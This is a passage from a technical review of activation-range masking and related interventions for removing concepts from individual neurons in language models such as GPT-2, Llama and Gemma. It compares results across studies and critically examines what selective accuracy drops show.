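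Haider and colleagues did this for hidden-state neurons in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, taking one activation per input at the position from which the model predicts the label. The activations for each concept formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution. In the neurons with the highest mean absolute activation, the distributions for different concepts often had distinct centres, while in lower-ranked neurons they overlapped more. In GPT-2, the bell shapes appeared in all 12 layers, but the centres began to separate only around the fifth or sixth.

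Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, found the same variety in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. On the four news topics, some of its neurons had completely overlapping distributions and others had clearly separate ones.

These distributions also depend on which inputs the researcher collects. If the sports headlines in a dataset are shorter than the rest, part of the shift in a neuron's activations may come from length. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes a way to control for this when studying neurons in a model that writes computer code. The researchers generate prompts that all contain the target construct, while surrounding properties such as nesting and length vary as they do in ordinary code. They then express the neuron's mean activation in units of its spread on ordinary input, and repeat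 the measurement with new prompts to see how much the result changes. Haider and colleagues used standard labelled datasets instead, so their ranges may partly reflect properties that are only correlated with a concept.

### Earlier work on activation levels

Research on image classifiers offers a precedent for the idea that a neuron's meaning depends on its activation level. Researchers usually described a neuron by what produced its highest activations, often the top 0.5%. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) also described what produced the lower activations. They worked mainly on the last layer of ResNet18, where a neuron is a feature map and so has an activation at every position in the image. They sorted each neuron's non-zero activations into five clusters by size and used the smallest and largest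 values in each cluster as the limits of a range $[\tau_1, \tau_2]$.

For each range they then searched for the best label $L$, a logical combination of up to three concepts such as "black or blue or sky". Let $M(x)$ be the positions in image $x$ where the activation falls in the range, and $S(x, L)$ the positions that show what the label describes. The best label is the one with the highest overlap,

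$$IoU = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap S(x, L)|}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup S(x, L)|},$$

which is 1 if the two sets of positions always coincide and 0 if they never meet.

One neuron's labels included a windmill, a closet and an amusement park, each for a different activation range. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that about 85% had unrelated labels across their full range. An earlier study that looked only at the highest activations found 31%. Part of the increase arises because five labels per neuron offer more chances of a mismatch than one. La Rosa and colleagues also caution that the judgments are subjective. They found that some ranges have no meaning. In 93% of the neurons, the lowest range got a generic label such as "black or blue or grey", and untrained networks produced the same kind of label.

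In an early form of range masking, La Rosa and colleagues masked the activations in one cluster at a time. Masking the lowest range changed 9.7% of the network's predictions, and masking each of the other four changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. They concluded that the network uses the full spectrum of activations. But the lowest range mostly had no specific concept attached, and masking it changed nearly as many predictions as masking the others. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the concepts in the labels were what mattered.

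Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, also gave each neuron several descriptions, but they studied language models and divided each neuron's activations by meaning rather than by level. They took 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, grouped them into five clusters of similar texts, and had a language model describe each cluster. Two clusters can therefore have the same activation level, and then no activation range would separate them. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, also clustered a neuron's activations by meaning, then refined each description by checking it against the neuron's activations.

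Kopf and colleagues also tried their method on lower activations. They scored a description by whether texts written to fit it activated the neuron more strongly than random texts did. In GPT-2 XL, the best of a neuron's five descriptions had an average AUC of 0.85 when the descriptions were based on texts from the top 1% of activations, but only 0.69 when they were based on texts from the lowest quarter. Descriptions of randomly chosen sentences scored 0.68. These scores are only limited evidence that low activations mean nothing, because the scoring method partly builds in that result. An accurate description of what makes a neuron *weakly* active would score poorly, because texts that fit it would activate the neuron weakly.

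Haider and colleagues looked for changes in meaning within a single concept's range. For a Llama neuron they associated with science and technology news, they collected science headlines whose activations fell at the bottom, middle and top of the range. Headlines at the bottom included one about mice that became marathon runners after a genetic change, those in the middle were about microprocessors, and those at the top leaned towards business, such as subscription plans and a stock exchange. The pattern is suggestive, but a language model identified the themes after Haider and colleagues had told it the topic labels and which part of the range each text came from.

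A neuron's effect on the output can also depend on how strongly it is activated. An exploratory experiment on Gemma-2-2B changed the activation of one MLP neuron in layer 18 at the end of the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Raising the activation by between 0.25 and 2 slightly increased the model's preference for "Austin" over the generic continuation "the". Setting it to zero, or changing it by a large amount in either direction, reduced that preference. Within the narrow range, the neuron seems to promote naming a specific place. This interpretation is based on one neuron with a small effect, around 0.1 to 0.15 logits, and the large changes may have reduced the preference simply because later layers seldom receive such values.

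### How close the distributions are to normal

A range built from a mean and a standard deviation describes a concept best if the concept's activations form a single hump. Haider and colleagues tested for a normal distribution, the standard bell curve, in three ways. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis measures how heavy its tails are. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They rescaled each neuron's activations to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and computed

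$$D = \max_x |F(x) - \Phi(x)|,$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of activations at or below $x$ and $\Phi(x)$ is the corresponding share for a normal distribution. They counted a neuron as practically normal if $D$ was at most 0.1. The table gives the lowest and highest results across five datasets.

| Measure | Normal distribution | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average skewness | 0 | −0.003 to 0.007 | −0.008 to 0.002 |
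| Average kurtosis | 3 | 3.16 to 3.99 | 3.02 to 3.94 |
| Share of neurons with $D \le 0.1$ | – | 91% to 99.95% | 94% to 100% |

The skewness result is an average over neurons, so a value close to 0 doesn't show that each neuron's activations are distributed symmetrically. The average would also be close to 0 if half of the neurons were strongly skewed to the left and half strongly to the right. The kurtosis figures suggest tails somewhat heavier than those of a normal distribution.

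The tolerance of 0.1 is lenient. With 2,000 activations, a conventional test at the 5% level would reject normality once $D$ exceeded about 0.02. Haider and colleagues chose a looser threshold because a strict test on that much data rejects distributions that differ from normal in ways too small to matter. But 0.1 also lets through distributions that are not bell-shaped. A flat distribution has a $D$ of 0.06. An even mixture of two bell curves whose centres lie 3.5 of their own standard deviations apart has two peaks with a deep dip between them, but its $D$ is 0.08.

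The second case matters for range masking because a range around the overall mean would be centred on the dip. Haider and colleagues argue that activations in separate clusters would show up in their statistics. This mixture would not show up in the tolerance alone, but its kurtosis is only 1.9, well below the averages they report. Together, these statistics make it likely that a typical neuron has one hump per concept, though they don't rule out exceptions.

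Range masking doesn't need the distributions to be exactly normal. By Chebyshev's inequality, at least 84% of the values in a distribution of any shape lie within 2.5 standard deviations of the mean, so a range with those bounds will capture most of a concept's activations. Whether it excludes the activations of other concepts depends on how far apart the centres are and how widely the values spread, which a test of normality doesn't measure.

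### From a distribution to a mask

Haider and colleagues call their method NeuronLens. For a target concept $c$ and one layer of the model, it works as follows.

1. As in whole-neuron masking, record the layer's activations on labelled inputs and select the neurons that rank highest for the concept.
2. For each selected neuron $j$, compute the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of its activations on the inputs $X_c$ that carry the concept:

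$$\mu_j = \frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x \in X_c} h_j(x), \qquad \sigma_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x \in X_c} \left(h_j(x) - \mu_j\right)^2}.$$

3. Set the neuron's activation range for the concept to

$$R_j = [\mu_j - \tau\sigma_j,\ \mu_j + \tau\sigma_j].$$

4. Run new inputs through the model and overwrite a selected neuron only when its activation falls inside its range:

$$h_j(x) \leftarrow \begin{cases} \phi(h_j(x)) & \text{if } h_j(x) \in R_j, \\ h_j(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

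The function $\phi$ determines the new value. In Haider and colleagues' main experiments it returns zero, but it could return a mean or any other replacement value used in whole-neuron masking. For Llama, they kept only inputs that the model classified correctly, 2,000 per concept, so those ranges describe the neurons' values when the model answers correctly.

The mask in step 4 is applied without the new input's label. It overwrites any activation inside the range, including one from a business headline that falls among the values typical of sports. The more often this happens, the less selective the mask is. Range masking can also affect some selected neurons and not others for the same input, so a business headline's activation may be overwritten in one neuron and left unchanged in another.

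The number $\tau$ sets the width of the range. Haider and colleagues used 2.5, which covers 98.8% of a normal distribution. If half of GPT-2's 768 hidden-state neurons are selected, about five of the 384 selected activations would still fall outside their ranges on an average sports headline and stay unmasked. A smaller $\tau$ would leave more of the concept in place, and as $\tau$ grows without limit, range masking becomes whole-neuron masking.

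To check their choice of $\tau$, Haider and colleagues varied it for GPT-2 on the news dataset. Accuracy on the target topic fell as the range widened, until it levelled off at 61% at a $\tau$ of 2.4. Accuracy on the other topics stayed above 93% up to a $\tau$ of 2.7 and had fallen to 88% at 4.5. Widening the range beyond about 2.5 therefore harmed the other topics but barely affected the target. This supports their choice for one model and one dataset. The best width for another neuron would depend on where its activations for other concepts lie, and a single $\tau$ for all neurons can't adjust for that.

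### Weakening an activation instead of erasing it

Setting an activation to zero treats every value in the range the same, whether it is at the centre or the edge. Three graded versions instead reduce the activation by a factor. Each formula applies only inside the range, and $h$ is the neuron's original activation.

Fixed dampening multiplies every activation in the range by the same number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

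$$\phi(h) = \alpha h.$$

Haider and colleagues took this method from earlier work on making language models less toxic, which applied it to whole neurons. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5. Some of the signal still reaches later layers, so the intervention disturbs them less.

Adaptive dampening, which they introduced themselves, makes the factor depend on the distance from the centre of the range:

$$\phi(h) = \beta \cdot \frac{|h - \mu_j|}{2.5\,\sigma_j} \cdot h.$$

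At the centre the factor is 0, which removes the activation. At the edges it is $\beta$, which Haider and colleagues also set to 0.5. They suppress values near the mean most, on the reasoning that these are the most typical of the concept. With this $\beta$, an activation just inside the range loses half its value, while one just outside is unchanged. Setting $\beta$ to 1 would remove this jump.

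Both versions look only at the target concept. Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), which Fereidouni and colleagues introduced, also takes the other concepts into account. Let $f_i(h)$ be the density of the neuron's activations at $h$ on inputs with concept $i$, that is, the height of that concept's curve. If there are $k$ concepts and all are equally common, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an activation $h$ came from the target concept $c$:

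$$\pi_c(h) = \frac{f_c(h)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(h)}.$$

APP then multiplies the activation by the probability that it came from one of the others:

$$\phi(h) = \left(1 - \pi_c(h)\right) h.$$

Fereidouni and colleagues apply this within 2.5 standard deviations of the target concept's mean, because further out there are too few activations to estimate the densities reliably. They estimate the curves by smoothing histograms and so do not have to assume a normal distribution. *GAPS* (2026) describes a similar calculation for two concepts and does assume one, with

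$$f_i(h) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma_i^2}} \exp\left(-\frac{(h - \mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right).$$

The purpose there is steering, which means changing activations to move a model's output from one concept towards another. The probability controls how the change applies to each neuron. With the normal formula, the researchers need to store only a mean, a variance and one precomputed constant per neuron and concept.

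APP assumes that the concepts are equally common. If the target is rare, a given activation is less likely to have come from it than APP calculates, so APP weakens the activation too much. APP also assumes that every activation came from one of the $k$ labelled concepts, so it divides the probability among them even when the text is about something else.

The formula also implies that APP weakens neurons that carry no information about the target. If all $k$ distributions are identical, $\pi_c$ is $1/k$ everywhere, so APP reduces the activation by that fraction. Such a neuron loses a quarter of its value with four news topics and 7% with 14 categories.

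### A worked example

Suppose a neuron responds to two concepts and has a normal distribution on each. On inputs with concept A its mean activation is 3.0, and on inputs with concept B it is 2.0. Both standard deviations are 0.5. Concept A is the target, and with a $\tau$ of 2.5 its range runs from

$$3.0 - 2.5 \times 0.5 = 1.75 \quad \text{to} \quad 3.0 + 2.5 \times 0.5 = 4.25.$$

An activation of 3.0 is at the centre of A's range. Range masking sets it to 0, and so does adaptive dampening, because the distance from the centre is 0. The density at 3.0 is 0.798 under A and 0.108 under B, so the probability that the activation came from A is $0.798 / 0.906 = 0.88$. APP leaves $0.12 \times 3.0$, or 0.36 before rounding the factor.

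An activation of 2.5 lies halfway between the two means, so it is equally likely to have come from either concept. Range masking still sets it to 0. Adaptive dampening multiplies it by $0.5 \times 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.2$, which leaves 0.5. APP halves it to 1.25.

An activation of 1.5 is outside A's range, so only whole-neuron masking changes it. The table adds fixed dampening and a fourth activation, 4.0.

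| Original activation | Whole-neuron masking | Range masking | Fixed dampening ($\alpha = 0.5$) | Adaptive dampening ($\beta = 0.5$) | APP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.01 |

Adaptive dampening and APP differ most at an activation of 4.0. This value is unusually high for A, so adaptive dampening leaves 1.6 of it. But it is far more unusual for B, whose mean is four standard deviations lower, so it almost certainly came from A, and APP removes nearly all of it. APP's result makes more sense for erasing A without harming B. However, APP leaves an activation of 4.3 unchanged because it lies just outside the range, although it is even more certain to have come from A. This affects only about 0.6% of A's activations.

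Fixed dampening has a different side effect. It turns an activation of 3.0 into 1.5, a value that B produces fairly often. Later layers cannot distinguish the dampened activation from an untouched 1.5, so the intervention may add evidence for B as well as remove evidence for A.

The range covers 98.8% of the activations from A, but it also covers 69% of the activations from B, whose mean of 2.0 lies inside it. On this neuron, range masking with zero would therefore leave B's activation intact on only 31% of inputs. Narrowing the range to a $\tau$ of 1 would reduce the share of B's activations inside it to 16%, but would also leave 32% of A's activations outside. If the means were four standard deviations apart instead of two, the original range would cover only 7% of B's activations.

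## Do range interventions remove a concept more selectively than whole-neuron masking?

A selective intervention lowers accuracy on the target concept but not on the auxiliary concepts. Range masking was more selective than whole-neuron masking in most of Haider and colleagues' tests, though in their largest model it still harmed the auxiliary concepts a lot. A second study, on different models, found that range masking had little or no advantage in accuracy over whole-neuron masking when applied to ordinary neurons.

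Haider and colleagues used BERT and GPT-2, both fine-tuned for the task, and Llama-3.2-3B, which was only given a few examples in its prompt. The datasets were AG-News (four news topics), Emotions (short texts labelled with six emotions) and DBPedia-14 (encyclopedia entries in 14 categories). For each target class, they ranked the hidden-state neurons of the penultimate layer by mean absolute activation. They then set the top 50% (30% in Llama) to zero, either on every input or only when a neuron's activation was within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean for the target class. The table gives the average fall in accuracy in percentage points, with a minus sign for a rise.

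| Model and dataset | Target, whole neuron | Target, range | Other classes, whole neuron | Other classes, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG-News | 27.1 | 26.1 | −1.2 | −1.3 |
| BERT, Emotions | 29.1 | 27.9 | −1.3 | −1.4 |
| BERT, DBPedia-14 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, Emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
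| Llama, AG-News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, Emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Range masking works best in GPT-2 on DBPedia-14. Accuracy on the target category falls almost as far as with whole-neuron masking, while accuracy on the other 13 categories falls by 1.5 points instead of 15.4. In BERT, the two methods have nearly the same effect on accuracy and differ only in how they affect the model's confidence in the other classes.

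Range masking was more selective than whole-neuron masking on Llama, but it still did a lot of damage beyond the target concept. Llama started at 100% accuracy on DBPedia-14 because the researchers kept only texts it had classified correctly. Whole-neuron masking cut its accuracy on the other categories to about 9%, close to the chance level of 7%, while range masking cut it to 34%.

Across GPT-2, Llama and the three datasets, range masking did less harm to the other classes than whole-neuron masking in 46 of 48 combinations of model and target class. The clearest exception was science news in GPT-2, where the other topics lost 8.0 points with range masking and 2.4 with whole-neuron masking. The model's confidence in those topics fell by 51 points with range masking and 4 with whole-neuron masking. Range masking can create an unfamiliar mixture of overwritten and untouched neurons, which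 may have caused the damage.

Range masking has a larger advantage when the classes' activations lie further apart. Haider and colleagues measured the overlap between pairs of classes. On DBPedia-14, it was below 25% in 86% of the comparisons for BERT, 67% for GPT-2 and only 27% for Llama. On Emotions, only 4% of Llama's comparisons were below 25%, and the other classes lost just 10 fewer points with range masking than with neuron masking. In both GPT-2 and Llama, the advantage was largest on DBPedia-14, smaller on AG-News and smallest on Emotions, and the share of low-overlap comparisons followed the same order. On two film-review datasets with only positive and negative labels, the two methods never differed by more than 2 points in accuracy on the other label.

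The 10-point advantage on Emotions is also uncertain. In this comparison, whole-neuron masking lowered the other emotions by 69.6 points. When the same researchers masked 30% of Llama's neurons on this dataset to compare ways of ranking neurons, the drop was 51.1 points, presumably because some detail of the set-up differed. That 18.5-point difference between two runs of whole-neuron masking is larger than the difference between whole-neuron and range masking.

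### The replacement value matters as much as the range

All the results above come from setting activations to zero. For Llama on DBPedia-14, Haider and colleagues also tried mean replacement, fixed dampening and adaptive dampening. The table shows plain averages over the 14 target categories, so its first two rows differ slightly from the earlier figures, which leave out the most extreme categories.

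| Intervention | Fall on target | Fall on other categories | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, whole neuron | 98.1 | 90.1 | 5.2 |
| Zero, range | 97.7 | 66.5 | 0.9 |
| Mean, whole neuron | 93.8 | 63.2 | 7.9 |
| Mean, range | 93.6 | 41.0 | 0.5 |
| Fixed dampening, whole neuron | 70.8 | 31.8 | 3.2 |
| Fixed dampening, range | 69.5 | 23.5 | 0.7 |
| Adaptive dampening, range | 69.4 | 19.1 | 0.5 |

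Range masking harms the other categories less than whole-neuron masking does for every replacement value tested with both methods. But whole-neuron masking with the mean harmed them slightly less than range masking with zeros, and it removed nearly as much of the target. So part of the harm from whole-neuron masking in the main experiments comes from setting activations to zero rather than from ignoring ranges.

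Haider and colleagues consider adaptive dampening the best balance. It does the least harm to the other categories, but it leaves the target much more intact than replacing activations with zeros or means does. Subtracting the fall on the other categories from the fall on the target puts mean replacement within the range slightly ahead, at 53 points to 50. It is unclear which factor the fixed-dampening rows used, because the paper gives 0.5 in the text and 0.125 in the heading of its results.

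### Grammar and punctuation

Range masking was more clearly selective in Llama when the concepts were small and concrete. Haider and colleagues collected sentences that stop just before a pronoun, an opening bracket, a final punctuation mark or a verb such as "do" or "does", and measured whether the model could still predict the missing item. For each concept, they used 400 sentences to rank neurons and compute ranges, masked the top 20% of neurons, and used 100 sentences to test the model.

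Across the 16 tests, accuracy on the target fell by an average of 70 points with either method. Accuracy on the alternatives fell by 29 points with whole-neuron masking and 7 with range masking. Whole-neuron masking was not selective for the exclamation mark. It lowered accuracy on the exclamation mark by 38 points and on the full stop and question mark by 59. Range masking lowered them by 42 and 18 points, respectively.

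These tests also ranked neurons differently, by the difference of class means, because ranking by mean absolute activation had caused more general damage. For pronouns, changing the ranking cut the rise in perplexity under whole-neuron masking from 8.9 to 2.0, and switching to range masking cut the rise further, to 0.6. So some of the damage from whole-neuron masking in the main experiments comes from their ranking, which favours neurons with large activations.

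### General damage

Masking whole neurons with zeros raised Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.0 to 11.6–12.8, depending on which dataset supplied the target classes. Range masking raised it only to 7.9–8.1. This is the largest and most consistent difference between the two methods.

However, low perplexity on Wikipedia text is weaker evidence of selectivity than it seems. The ranges describe a neuron's values at the position where the model predicts a class label. On ordinary Wikipedia words, the same neuron's values may often fall outside that range, so range masking has no effect. Low perplexity therefore shows that the mask rarely disturbs ordinary text, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the mask can affect sports news without also affecting business news.

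Haider and colleagues also gave the masked model questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Source of the target classes | Whole-neuron masking | Range masking |
|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 51.0% | 53.3% |
| Emotions | 52.6% | 52.6% |
| DBPedia-14 | 50.7% | 53.5% |

The unmasked model scored 53%. Range masking did as well or better each time, but the differences are small. The single-class changes in the appendix are all multiples of half a point, which would fit a sample of 200 questions. A score of 53% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the slight improvements after range masking are probably noise.

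### Layers and widths

The choice of layer affected the results much more than the choice of method. Haider and colleagues masked 20% of the neurons in each of GPT-2's 12 layers, one layer at a time, on the Emotions dataset. The table shows the average drop in accuracy across the six emotions for four of the layers.

| Layer | Target, whole neuron | Others, whole neuron | Target, range | Others, range |
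|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71.9 | 84.0 | 50.7 | 55.9 |
| 6 | 68.6 | 77.3 | 38.4 | 37.5 |
| 9 | 50.9 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 43.7 |
| 12 | 57.1 | 6.0 | 57.0 | 4.5 |

In the third and sixth layers, neither method removes an emotion selectively. Range masking harms the other emotions less there, but it also harms the target less. If selectivity is measured as the drop in performance on the target minus the drop on the other emotions, range masking is more selective in 7 of the 12 layers and whole-neuron masking in 5. In layer 10, range masking lowered performance on the other emotions by 23 points, compared with 14 for whole-neuron masking, though it also lowered performance on the target more. The researchers used results like these to choose a late layer for their main experiments, so those experiments test range masking in a layer where it works well.

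The AG-News test that supported a range width of about 2.5 standard deviations gave a very different score from the main experiment. With a width of 2.4, GPT-2 still scored 61% on the target topic, but in the main experiment, which used a width of 2.5 on the same data, it scored about 10%. The width test must have used a different setting, perhaps fewer neurons, but Haider and colleagues do not report the difference. The test is therefore weak evidence of how much of a topic range masking removes.

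### Steering and directional ablation

Whole-neuron masking is not the only alternative to range masking. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the hidden state instead of overwriting neurons. Haider and colleagues computed the difference $r$ between Llama's average activations on the target topic and on the other topics, and subtracted twice that difference in the middle of the network, at layer 14:

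$$x' = x - 2r.$$

They chose this multiple because it was the most precise of several they tried. For the comparison, they applied range masking to every neuron of the vector, using a narrower range of one standard deviation. Each cell below gives the drop on the target topic, followed by the average drop on the other topics.

| Target topic | Steering | Range masking |
|---|---|---|
| World | 3.3 / 15.6 | 95.0 / 18.8 |
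| Sports | 98.3 / 1.1 | 97.5 / 33.8 |
| Business | 100.0 / 35.0 | 91.2 / 28.7 |
| Science | 98.3 / 3.3 | 88.7 / 39.2 |

Unlike range masking, steering removed sports and science almost cleanly, but on world news it harmed the other topics more than the target. Steering also raised perplexity by 0.9 to 1.4, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for range masking. Haider and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable apart from perplexity and the failure on world news, which understates how well steering worked on sports and science, its two best topics. Range masking is more dependable across these four topics, but a researcher who only wanted to suppress sports news would do better with steering.

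The two methods can also be combined. In a further experiment, the researchers steered only the neurons whose activations lay in the target's range. Perplexity rose by between 0.9 and 1.8, compared with between 2.2 and 5.7 for unrestricted steering in the same set-up. Accuracy on the other topics fell less than with unrestricted steering when the target was world news or sports, but more when it was business or science.

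Directional ablation, which removes everything the hidden state contains along the direction of $r$, failed outright. With $\hat{r}$ for the vector $r$ scaled to length 1, the formula is

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{T}x.$$

Llama's accuracy fell to zero on every target topic and by 92 to 100 points on the others, and its perplexity rose by about 900 to 1,070. The formula also deletes any component along $r$ that stays the same across topics. These losses may therefore be an extreme case of the problem with zeroing a constant that later layers depend on. If so, replacing the component with its mean would have been a fairer test.

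### Other models

Fereidouni and colleagues tested range masking on two further models, Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They call the second "DeepSeek-R1", but it is a much smaller model than DeepSeek-R1 and is based on Llama. Three of the study's four authors also worked on NeuronLens, so it is not an independent replication. A brief search found no replication by another group.

The closest independent evidence is Oikarinen and Weng's finding, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect. This is a reason to study the rest of the neuron's range, but it doesn't show whether masking one concept's range leaves other concepts intact.

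Fereidouni and colleagues intervened in the last layer, only at the position where the model predicts the label. They added two datasets that label single words, one by part of speech, such as noun or verb, and the other by type of named entity. They measured selectivity as the fall in accuracy on the target concept minus the average fall on the other concepts, so higher values mean more selective removal. Selectivity for Gemma's ordinary neurons was as follows, in percentage points.

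| Dataset | Selectivity, whole neuron | Selectivity, range | Rise in perplexity, whole neuron | Rise in perplexity, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 11.5 | 15.1 | 22.9 | 2.3 |
| AG-News | 9.6 | 8.1 | 16.9 | 1.0 |
| Emotions | 3.8 | 3.6 | 17.4 | 0.8 |
| DBPedia-14 | 16.9 | 16.8 | 10.9 | 0.7 |
| Named entities | 13.4 | 13.5 | 23.6 | 2.0 |

Range masking shows a clear advantage in accuracy only for parts of speech, though it again raised perplexity much less than whole-neuron masking did. In the DeepSeek model, range masking was more selective on all five datasets, but by at most 6 points. The large advantages found in GPT-2 and Llama therefore do not appear in every model, even when some of the same researchers run the test.

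APP, the graded method based on posterior probabilities, had mixed results on these neurons too. Its selectivity on AG-News in Gemma was 34.7 points, four times that of range masking, but its selectivity on DBPedia-14 and named entities was lower than range masking's. APP acts on every neuron in the layer, while range masking acted on the top 20% or 30%, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the formula.

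### Ranges in sparse autoencoder features

If overlapping activations limit range masking, it should work better on units whose activations overlap less. Fereidouni and colleagues tested this with sparse autoencoders. They first measured how well each unit separates the $k$ concepts of a dataset. With $f_i$ for the distribution of the unit's activations on concept $i$, $M$ for the average of all $k$ distributions and $H$ for entropy, the separability score is

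$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}.$$

The numerator is the information gain Kadir and colleagues used to rank neurons, applied to equally common concepts. The score is 0 if all the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. It is about 0.70 for two normal distributions whose means are two standard deviations apart. A layer's score is the average over its units.

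On DBPedia-14, Gemma's ordinary neurons scored 0.405, while features from autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 features scored 0.621 and 0.680, respectively. Autoencoder features scored higher on all five datasets and in both models. The definition may inflate their scores, though, because it automatically gives a 1 to any unit that is active on only one concept. A feature that is active on a handful of inputs could meet that condition by chance, while ordinary neurons are active on every input.

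The researchers then repeated the masking with four autoencoders for Gemma. They used five datasets and measured selectivity by both accuracy and confidence, which gives 40 comparisons between autoencoder features and ordinary neurons for each intervention. They also tested AURA, which multiplies each unit by a fixed factor based on how well the unit detects the target. The table shows how often each intervention was more selective on autoencoder features. The paper reports the totals for AURA, APP and full masking, and the rest are derived from its results.

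| Intervention | Accuracy (of 20) | Confidence (of 20) | Total (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURA | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| APP | 19 | 19 | 38 |
| Adaptive dampening | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Range masking | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Full masking | 15 | 4 | 19 |

Fereidouni and colleagues conclude that partial interventions benefit from the better separation of autoencoder features, while full masking does not. This holds for APP and AURA, but range masking benefited about as rarely as full masking. APP and AURA both use information about the other concepts, while range masking uses only the target concept's distribution. AURA treats every activation of a unit alike, so its success also shows that an intervention can be selective without using ranges.

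Masking the range was still more selective, measured by accuracy, than masking the whole feature in 18 of the 20 combinations of autoencoder and dataset, compared with 2 of the 5 datasets for Gemma's ordinary neurons. On parts of speech, masking whole features was completely unselective. In one autoencoder, it lowered accuracy on the target and on the other word classes by the same 67.6 points. Haider and colleagues also report an autoencoder experiment on DBPedia-14, but its figures match these to within rounding, so it appears to be the same set of runs rather than further evidence.

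Across all models and datasets, settings with higher separability scores also allowed more selective interventions. The correlation was 0.70 for range masking and 0.66 for full masking. If range masking worked by exploiting the separation between concepts, we would expect a larger difference between these correlations. Both correlations also combine data from ordinary neurons and autoencoder features, which differ in many ways besides separability.

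In the DeepSeek model, better selectivity came with a larger rise in perplexity. On ordinary neurons, APP raised perplexity by 0.03 to 0.27 and range masking by 0.4 to 1.3. On autoencoder features, APP raised it by 1.3 to 7.1 and range masking by 1.9 to 15.4. In Gemma, however, range masking usually raised perplexity less on autoencoder features than on ordinary neurons.

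## Does a selective drop show that the range carries the concept?

A selective drop is too weak to support Haider and colleagues' description of activation ranges, rather than neurons, as the fundamental unit of interpretability. They take the selectivity of range masking as evidence about how networks store concepts, but the range for sports news comes from a neuron's values on sports headlines, so the mask acts mostly on those headlines. Most of the damage then falls there, whether or not later layers use those values to identify sports. This objection follows from the definition of range masking and does not come from a published critique.

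### Selective damage without reliance

The earlier toy network shows how this can happen. Its output is $\sigma(6b + 0.5c - 8)$, where $b$ marks headlines that name a team and $c$ is nearly constant at 10. Suppose $c$ also varies slightly with the topic, from 10.05 to 10.10 on sports headlines and from 9.90 to 9.95 on all others. This variation changes the output by less than half a percentage point and never changes a label.

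If the values are evenly spread, the range for sports at $\tau = 2.5$ runs from about 10.04 to 10.11 and contains every sports value and no others. Range masking with zero therefore removes the constant from sports headlines only, and the network gives each of them at most a 12% probability of being sports. Accuracy falls from 90% to 0% on sports headlines and stays at 90% on the rest. The drop is perfectly selective, although the network makes no practical use of the difference that defines the range.

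A range mask both detects certain inputs and disrupts how the model processes them. If we trained a probe to recognise sports headlines and wiped the whole layer whenever it detected one, we would ruin accuracy on sports and leave the other topics alone. But this would show only that a probe can decode sports news from the layer. A selective drop under range masking therefore partly measures how well the concept can be decoded, rather than whether the model uses it.

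### How often the mask acts on other concepts

The trigger rate of a range is the share of inputs on which the neuron's activation falls inside it. Suppose a neuron's activations are normally distributed with the same spread on every concept, and another concept's mean lies $d$ standard deviations from the target's. The trigger rate on that other concept is

$$\Phi(\tau - d) - \Phi(-\tau - d),$$

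where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. The table uses a $\tau$ of 2.5. Its last column gives the average number of activations that escape the mask when it covers 384 neurons, or half of GPT-2's hidden state, and all of them have the same $d$.

| Distance $d$ | Trigger rate | Activations left unmasked, of 384 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the target itself) | 0.988 | 5 |
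| 1 | 0.933 | 26 |
| 2 | 0.691 | 118 |
| 3 | 0.309 | 266 |
| 4 | 0.067 | 358 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 382 |

For a single neuron, range masking is almost the same as whole-neuron masking until the concepts are well separated. When they are one standard deviation apart, range masking overwrites 93% of the other concept's activations, and at two standard deviations it overwrites more than two thirds.

Even when each neuron's activations overlap across topics, many neurons together can still distinguish the target. At a distance of one standard deviation, about 5 activations fall outside their ranges on a sports headline and about 26 on a business headline. If the neurons varied independently, checking whether more than 12 activations fell outside would classify more than 99% of these headlines correctly. Real neurons are correlated, so the separation would be less sharp, but combining many weak differences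 would still help.

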